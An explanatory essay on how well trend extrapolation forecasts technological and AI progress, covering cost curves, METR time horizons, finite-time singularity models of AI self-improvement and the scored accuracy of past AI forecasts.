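The cost of many technologies has fallen by a fairly steady percentage each year for decades, although the improvements depended on ideas that nobody had at the start. The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how much error to expect when extending such trends.

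### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Equal changes in the logarithm are equal percentage changes in cost. The shocks accumulate, so after a shock raises the cost, the cost continues from that higher level instead of returning to its earlier trend. The forecaster averages the yearly changes over the last m years and assumes the cost will keep changing at that rate for the next τ years.

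This forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and if each has variance σ², then τ years of them add σ²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated rate will also be slightly off, because it comes from only m noisy years. Its variance is σ²/m, and since the forecaster repeats the same mistake for τ years, it adds σ²τ²/m. The total is roughly

σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With five years of data, the part in brackets is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for a forecast 20 years ahead. Error in the estimated rate accounts for 80 of that 100. For solar panels σ is about 0.15, so the typical error after 20 years would be a factor of about 4.5. A forecaster who knew the true rate would still typically be off by a factor of about 2 because of the shocks. Nobody can reduce this error by studying past costs alone, but other information might help. Solar prices stalled in the mid-2000s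 partly because purified silicon ran short, and someone who followed the silicon industry could have predicted the shortage.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the records of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. Using more years of data also made the forecasts more accurate, as expected if the underlying rates are stable. At horizons beyond about 11 years, costs fell a little more slowly than forecast.

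These results probably overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop. The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, which is a problem for forecasting AI.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar module prices did reasonably well. They predicted that modules, which cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024 modules sold for roughly 10 cents a watt, which was below the middle of the forecast for that year, about 27 cents, but inside its 95% range.

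Another way to forecast costs is Wright's law, under which each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Switching methods would not have avoided most of the surprises.

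### How often technologies jump

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but the breaks in their tests were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. In a study published in 2020, AI Impacts searched for the most extreme breaks. It found ten events that each advanced some measure of technology by more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The first nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by thousands of years' worth of progress at that rate. Other events on the list were the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the *Great Eastern*, a ship far larger than any before it.

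The researchers chose many of these cases because they suspected a jump, so the list can't be used to estimate how often ordinary trends break. The cases do show that large jumps are possible, and that whether one appears depends on the measure. For example, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived.

A jump may also surprise only the people who rely on the trend to forecast it. The *Great Eastern* took about four years to build beside the Thames, and anyone who saw it under construction could have forecast a record-breaking ship. The atomic bomb was a secret, but the people building it expected it. A superintelligence with access to the relevant laboratories might foresee many jumps that an outsider extrapolating from past data would miss.

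### From small training runs to large ones

AI companies have their own version of trend forecasting. A language model learns by predicting the next word or fragment of a word in a huge collection of text, and its error at this task, called the loss, falls smoothly as the company uses more computing power to train it. Researchers describe the relationship with a scaling law such as

L = L₀ + aC^(−b),

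where L is the loss, C is the computing power used, and a and b are numbers estimated from experiments. L₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing, since nobody can always guess how a stranger's sentence will end. A company can train a series of small models, fit the curve and read off the loss of a model thousands of times larger before paying for it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

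This is one of the best forecasts anyone has made about AI, but most people want to know whether a model can write working software or plan an experiment, not what its loss will be. A small, smooth improvement in loss can bring a sudden change in such abilities. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about once in 200 attempts. At 95% it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a leap, which they could have predicted by tracking accuracy on single steps.

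Better measurement solves the problem in that example, but often not in practice, because forecasters may not know which steps a task requires and the loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model could become much better at organic chemistry with hardly any effect on that average. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern.

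Companies also improve their models after this first stage of training, for example by rewarding them for correct answers. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its main models. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training. The loss then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The comparison is uncertain because the models split up text differently and OpenAI measured the losses on a small sample.

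Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the figures by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is somewhat overstated, since OpenAI had also used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's score on part of a programming test. But small models already scored some points on that test, and it is much harder to predict when a model will first do something that no smaller model can do.

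A 2023 forecast that AI would improve only as fast as the loss fell would have badly underestimated progress over the next three years. Fisher and Severini recount the inventor Ray Kurzweil's long-standing argument that individual technologies level off but new ones take over, so overall progress stays exponential. Recent AI history fits his description, but this does not mean that a replacement will always arrive in time. The loss curve also did not indicate what the replacement would be.

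### The METR time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, devised a measure called the time horizon, which can track progress across very different models. It is the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system six times on every task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

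A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds at about half of the test tasks that take people two hours, though the AI itself is usually several times faster. This does not show that it can do half of all two-hour jobs, because the test tasks have clear instructions and results that can be checked automatically. The human times are also those of someone new to the project, who may need much longer than a regular employee.

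The first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given a horizon of about seven hours by then.

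The trend remained exponential, but its rate changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on several measures around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies train these models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check.

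METR's November tests support this warning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which made it difficult to confirm that progress had sped up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.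 If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same, but the rate would change if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the trend is misleading even if METR has measured it correctly. He compares it with records of what AI systems do inside AI companies. He calculates that on real work they reach 80% success only for tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's chart imply tasks more than 30 times longer at the same success rate, and he finds that the gap is growing.

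The measured growth in task length depends heavily on the success rate used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. In October they also completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher share than they had managed in March on tasks half as long. At that success rate, the length of task they could complete had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. The slow growth Naam describes is for tasks that AI does reliably. METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% success on its own tidy tasks, so its chart would not have shown this difference.

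### What a wrong rate costs

If a forecaster extrapolates exponential growth two years ahead from a 27-hour horizon, the two rates give very different answers. Doubling every 7 months gives 2^(24/7), or about 11-fold growth, and a horizon of about 290 hours, roughly seven weeks of full-time work. Doubling every 3.6 months gives 2^(24/3.6), or about 100-fold growth, and a horizon of about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

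In Farmer and Lafond's formula, this kind of error produces the τ²/m term, which dominates long forecasts. Their remedy is to use more years of data, but that works only if the rate stays the same. Because AI progress has sped up, including data from 2019 makes the estimated rate too low. Using only the latest two years avoids this problem but leaves few models to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra describes facing this choice early in 2026 and raising her forecast only slightly above the older trend.

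Forecasts of when a trend will reach a given level are less sensitive to the assumed growth rate than forecasts of its level on a given date. For example, the METR time horizon needs 2.6 more doublings to reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. That would take about 18 months at the slower rate and 9 or 10 at the faster one. Errors in the starting point matter even less. If today's horizon were 2.3 times shorter, the date would be about four months later at the faster rate.

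The rate could change again. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing for training by reward and could no longer increase that share quickly. METR's latest doubling time still works out to about tenfold growth a year, so no slowdown was clearly visible by November.

AI systems might also speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had become roughly twice as fast, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish,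 who agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, in which case progress could slow when spending growth does. If METR is right, growth could become faster than exponential. The METR data up to March 2025 fitted an exponential much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time, but they predate most of the acceleration.

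### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

Forecasters can extend a trend only after it has begun. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that someone who looked at speech recognition scores in 2013 could have estimated the 2015 scores, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should use two methods. For tasks that AI can already do to some degree, extending the trend is often more reliable. For tasks that AI can't do at all, it is better to estimate their difficulty from how much computing the human brain uses, how much training data is available and how many resources it takes to check the results. Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it cannot yet do, so people who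 only extend trends will underestimate that value.

His evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would be a better version of current AI. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well only where a programmer could write down rules for every situation. Neural networks soon learned to do many things that nobody could write rules for. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

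Erdil makes the same complaint about a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from studies suggesting that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those, or 4.6% of the total. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for slightly better versions of the language models of the time, but not for the AI that would exist ten years later.

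Erdil estimates when AI might match people at everything by starting from the brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. By the age of 30, a person has used about 10²⁴ calculations to learn. AI companies already train models with more than that, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and Erdil argues from thermodynamics that it cannot have used more than about 10⁴⁵ calculations. People had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ by 2025, and he expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 tenfold steps between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the chance of reaching it within the next three steps is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10% because people can compensate for a worse method with more computing.

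The same approach also predicts the order in which AI should gain abilities. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, but very little time to improve scientific reasoning, so Erdil expects AI to catch up with people sooner in science than in physical skills. Progress on open mathematical problems since he wrote fits this prediction. Extrapolating test scores could not have produced this prediction for abilities that AI did not yet have.

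But Erdil picked examples where extrapolation failed, and he did not compare the two methods across a large set of forecasts, as Farmer and Lafond did for costs. His best-known example of reasoning from difficulty is Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, which nobody can score yet. Kurzweil also needed Moore's law to get a date, and Erdil needs the thousandfold growth in computing. Reasoning from difficulty can suggest how much computing a task requires, but a forecaster still has to extend a trend to say when that much computing will be available.

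The 20% also depends heavily on spreading the probability evenly over 15 steps, which Erdil does because he has no good way to narrow the range. If someone had reason to believe a good enough method lay within the first six steps, the same calculation would give 50%.

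## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

An exponential trend takes the same time for every doubling, so it stays finite at every date. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the curve can have a finite-time singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity on a definite date. Suppose computers design their own successors, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, so the curve reaches infinity at the end of the fourth year. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this example in 1985, as Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

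### The doomsday equation

The best-known curve of this kind comes from a 1960 article in the journal Science by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years and found that one formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7%:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N approaches infinity. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the margin of error was five and a half years, and the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

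The theory behind the formula was that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might invent more, live better and grow even faster. Most other animals compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to get attention, and recommended cutting the average family to just over two children.

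The formula gives these figures, in billions, beside the real ones:

| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the curve predicted. A list kept by the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby includes a 1987 item in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The curve overtook it soon afterwards. On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people.

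The slowdown showed in the growth rate long before the total population fell below the curve. The growth rate peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970. Between 1974 and 1987 the population grew from 4 to 5 billion, or about 1.7% a year, while the curve rose 2.1% a year. The total stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s only because it had started above it.

The curve failed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Larger populations may well have gone on inventing more, but as people became richer, better educated and able to get contraceptives, they chose smaller families, which broke the link between progress and population growth. More population counts from before 1960 would not have revealed this, although someone who studied why couples have children might have predicted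 the change.

### Other fits and other dates

Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data up to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns von Foerster's kind of curve into a nearly straight line falling to zero. From 1700 to 2000 the data follow such a line, which would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. Before 1700 they follow a slower curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. A forecaster in 1700 with these data would therefore have put the date eleven centuries later than the 1700–2000 fit does. Von Foerster and his co-authors had calculated that Elizabeth I, a century earlier, could have found their date to within 110 years. The two calculations use different data and formulas, and population estimates for early centuries are rough.

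Curves fitted to the same data can reach infinity on very different dates. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted a simple formula to population figures up to 1998 and got 2078. They settled on 2052, give or take ten years, after adding regular oscillations to the curve and comparing it with economic output and share prices. They warned that direct fits were "highly degenerate", meaning that many different curves matched the data almost equally well. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers try different fits themselves, and notes that von Foerster's formula also fits reasonably well with a date around 2100 if its exponent is 1.17 instead of 0.99.

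The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model with random shocks to thousands of years of estimated world economic output. The model implied that output would almost certainly explode, with a median date of 2047. Roodman called this implausible, but thought it was a sign that the world economy tends more towards instability than steady growth. When he added natural resources to the model, the infinities disappeared, and an explosion could then lead to a collapse.

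The predicted date also moves later as new data arrive. Roodman's model predicts infinite output in 2010 when fitted only to data up to 1970, in 2022 with data up to 1990, and in 2038 with data up to 2010.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation for the delay. New ideas get harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the number of people looking for them grows fast enough. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who found more ideas. Growth has not accelerated since about 1880, as one would expect if extra output no longer increases the population. AI might restore this feedback loop, because companies can spend extra output on more AIs that do research.

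In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil extended trends in computing to arrive at 2045, the most famous date for the technological singularity. He chose that year because he estimated that the new machine intelligence would then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote, not because his growth curves reached infinity. Kurzweil thought the rate of exponential growth was itself increasing, but, as Ord notes, he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

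Kurzweil's date therefore depends on the level of machine intelligence he chose. If machine intelligence doubled every year, choosing a level a thousand times higher would make the date ten years later. On von Foerster's curve the choice of level hardly matters, because the population reaches a trillion about two months before the curve reaches infinity, and a quadrillion less than two hours before.

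### Self-improvement as an equation

Suppose x measures how capable AI systems are, and that better systems improve AI faster. A simple equation for this is

dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε).

The number a is the growth rate at the start, when x is 1. The number ε determines whether growth speeds up. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If it is negative, the growth rate falls as x rises. If it is positive, each doubling is shorter than the one before, and the solution is

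x(t) = (1 − aεt)^(−1/ε),

which reaches infinity when t = 1/(aε). Starting from growth of 10% a year, the equation gives these values:

| ε | x after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 5.08 | 100 years |
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | never |
| −0.1 | 1.63 | 2.59 | 4.05 | never |

After five years, the last three rows are within about 3% of each other, though one curve reaches infinity and the others never do. A real forecaster would not know a either, which makes the top row hard to identify too, even though it is further from the rest. Exponential growth of 11.5% a year also gives 1.78 after five years, and it stays within about 2% of the curve that explodes in year 20 throughout that time. Someone whose measurements were off by 5% could not tell the two curves apart.

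By year 15 the difference is obvious, but only five years are left before the top curve reaches infinity. Small errors in the predicted date then cause large errors in the predicted level. In year 19 the top curve has reached 400, while a forecaster who expected infinity in year 21 instead of year 20 would have predicted about 110.

Measuring the growth rate directly is also hard. If ε is 0.1, doubling x raises the growth rate from 10% to only about 10.7%. The yearly shocks to solar panel costs in the last section were about 15%. With shocks that large, even a 400-year average would typically be wrong by more than 0.7 percentage points. Watching the trend more carefully is therefore a poor way to find ε when it is close to zero, where its exact value matters most.

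### Whether a better forecaster could measure it

A forecaster could learn more by running experiments than by waiting. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) suggests giving research projects randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring the effect on their progress. A superintelligence inside an AI company could run many such trials at once, and could also vary the number of AI researchers. These trials could remove much of the uncertainty about today's ε, but outsiders cannot reduce it without the companies' data.

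However, ε may not stay at its current value. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a finite-time singularity without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. His clearest example is growth in which dx/dt equals x multiplied by its natural logarithm. The measured ε on this curve is about 0.14 when x is a thousand and 0.07 when x is a million. Because ε is always positive, growth always accelerates, but ε falls just fast enough that x never reaches infinity in finite time. A process that is slowing down today could also later accelerate enough to reach infinity in finite time.

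Ord also points out that improvement comes in rounds. An AI system has to design its successor, which must then be trained and tested before it can design the next one. If every round takes at least a week, at most 53 rounds can finish in a year. Each round adds a finite amount to x, so x cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the improvements are. A true singularity requires the length of a round to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time.

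Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI systems took over the work, settle into a much faster exponential once rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. This could still be dangerous, because even if AI made research ten times faster and then no faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

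### Estimates for AI research

The most direct evidence comes from how much progress AI researchers have made for their effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard economic model in which λ is how strongly progress responds to the amount of research, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, and better software increases the effective number of AI researchers in proportion, then ε = λ − β. Growth accelerates when the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, is above 1.

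Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging their results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε = 0.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a first doubling of 4.5 months and find that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. By the same arithmetic, the curve would reach infinity about two months later. They do not expect this, because r must fall below 1 at some point as progress approaches physical limits.

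These estimates are far too imprecise to give a date. If β stays at 1.01, the curve reaches infinity about 10 months after full automation when r is 1.9, and nearly three years after when r is 1.2. If r is below 1, the curve never reaches infinity, and two of the three 90% ranges include values below 1. The average λ is also suspiciously high. In the usual version of the model it is at most 1, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

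Chan and colleagues list errors that could make estimates of r too high or too low. Companies were rapidly adding computing power during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of people publishing papers in each area, which could bias the result either way.

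The largest doubt concerns computing power, because an AI company with a million automated researchers would still have to share its computers among their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to test whether research work can replace computing power, and got opposite results from their two models. In the model where experiments must grow with the largest AI systems, extra researchers help little without extra computers. Ho and Whitfill calculated that if computing accounts for about two-thirds of research output, the returns to research work alone fall to roughly a third, which puts r below 1.

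Even a severe shortage of computing might allow a large one-off gain. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses an economic formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress only about 30 times faster. That speed is finite, but a year's progress would take less than two weeks. The essay quotes Epoch AI as saying that nobody has a good estimate of the number that determines this limit.

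### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve itself until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such sustained growth would be extraordinary, so people who predict it need extraordinarily good evidence, and a brief period of acceleration is not enough. World population growth, for example, accelerated for centuries and then stopped accelerating.

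Thorstad criticises two philosophers for relying on weak evidence. David Chalmers argued that small increases in a designer's ability can produce large improvements in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer when an average person could not have. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Nick Bostrom described a model in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. The model assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. Bostrom supported this by supposing that computing power had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort.

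Thorstad is right that this undermines Bostrom's assumption, but the same figures are less damaging to the newer models, which already include ideas getting harder to find. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of a few million. If the research workforce had grown in proportion, as the models assume for AI, it would have grown far more than the required eighteenfold. This comparison favors the models, because chips also need expensive factories, and a computer with twice as many transistors is not twice as good a researcher.

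Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, because exponential increases in computing have brought only linear improvements in chess ratings and several other measures of performance. But Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithmic. When a rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor each year, so the same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Thorstad's evidence therefore does not settle how fast intelligence grows, and neither do his opponents' figures that rely on a different scale.

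His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits and scarce resources constrain growth in the same way. These are good reasons not to expect infinite growth, and they make growth over many orders of magnitude doubtful. They are weaker reasons to rule out an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, because a tenfold speed-up would be enough to compress years of progress into months or less.

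Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that an explosion is possible but that the evidence is preliminary. They think AI has not yet made research productive enough to start one. As part of their case, they cite the speed at which automation is advancing. Anthropic reported that AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. This makes the question more urgent, but it does not answer Thorstad, who had already granted that AI might match people and was asking what would happen next.

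### What happens at the infinite point

By the time a growth equation reaches infinity, it has stopped describing the world, but forecasting may still be possible. Johansen and Sornette call such singularities idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". World population stopped following von Foerster's curve decades before the date when the curve reaches infinity. Anyone who knew that the population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by about 70 million a year could have predicted the population on that date to within about 1%.

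Some quantities could reach infinity in reality without anything strange happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, that time is infinite, though its accuracy has only risen to 100%. The METR time horizon is a similar measure. An AI with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in METR's tests, however long they were, but it could still be worse than people at other things.

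The unpredictability Vinge had in mind does not require a curve that reaches infinity either. If AI ability grew by a steady 10% a year, ε would be zero and the curve would stay finite on every date, but AI could still become more intelligent than any person. People would then be unable to foresee its ideas in detail, although they could extend the curve of its progress as easily as before.

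## How human forecasts of AI have turned out

Most AI forecasts are human judgements, often informed by a trend line. Since 2022, researchers have collected many of them as probabilities or numerical estimates with deadlines, so that anyone can check how accurate they were.

Most older forecasts gave only a date. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when AI would match humans. More than a third of the predictors expected it in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error. Vinge allowed slightly longer than most, writing in 1993 that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Hardly anyone thinks they had it by 2023, though his range ran to 2030.

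### Three years ahead and one year ahead

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 169 people spent four months making forecasts and discussing them in several stages. Some were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The others were experts, many of them in the subjects of the questions.

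By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests. Three were about MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the chance each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

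| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58 (lower is better). A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

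The experts may have done better on AI because experts expect fast progress in their own field and AI did progress fast, rather than because they understood it better. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen, for example, did not progress fast. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

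Forecasts made only a year ahead did much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. FrontierMath tests AI on extremely hard mathematics problems, SWE-Bench Verified on fixing real software faults, Cybench on hacking contests, and OSWorld on simple computer tasks. RE-Bench measures machine learning research on a scale where a human expert scores 1.

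| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |

Some of the forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Over the five tests, about 81% of these ranges did contain it, so the forecasters were well calibrated overall. On Cybench, only 70% did. Epoch AI suggests this was because some people judged the test to be hard without looking at how fast scores were rising, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

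The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. In December 2024, while people were still filling in the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high, so the combined forecasts were almost exactly right.

These forecasters did worse on questions that were not about test scores. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the actual figure. They put the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasters' average Brier score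 on these three questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

The respondents were an atypical group, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Despite this confidence, the group underestimated AI revenue by almost half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better on the five tests than those who expected them later, so forecasters' long-term views were a poor guide to their accuracy over one year.

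### Experts, company leaders and AI 2027

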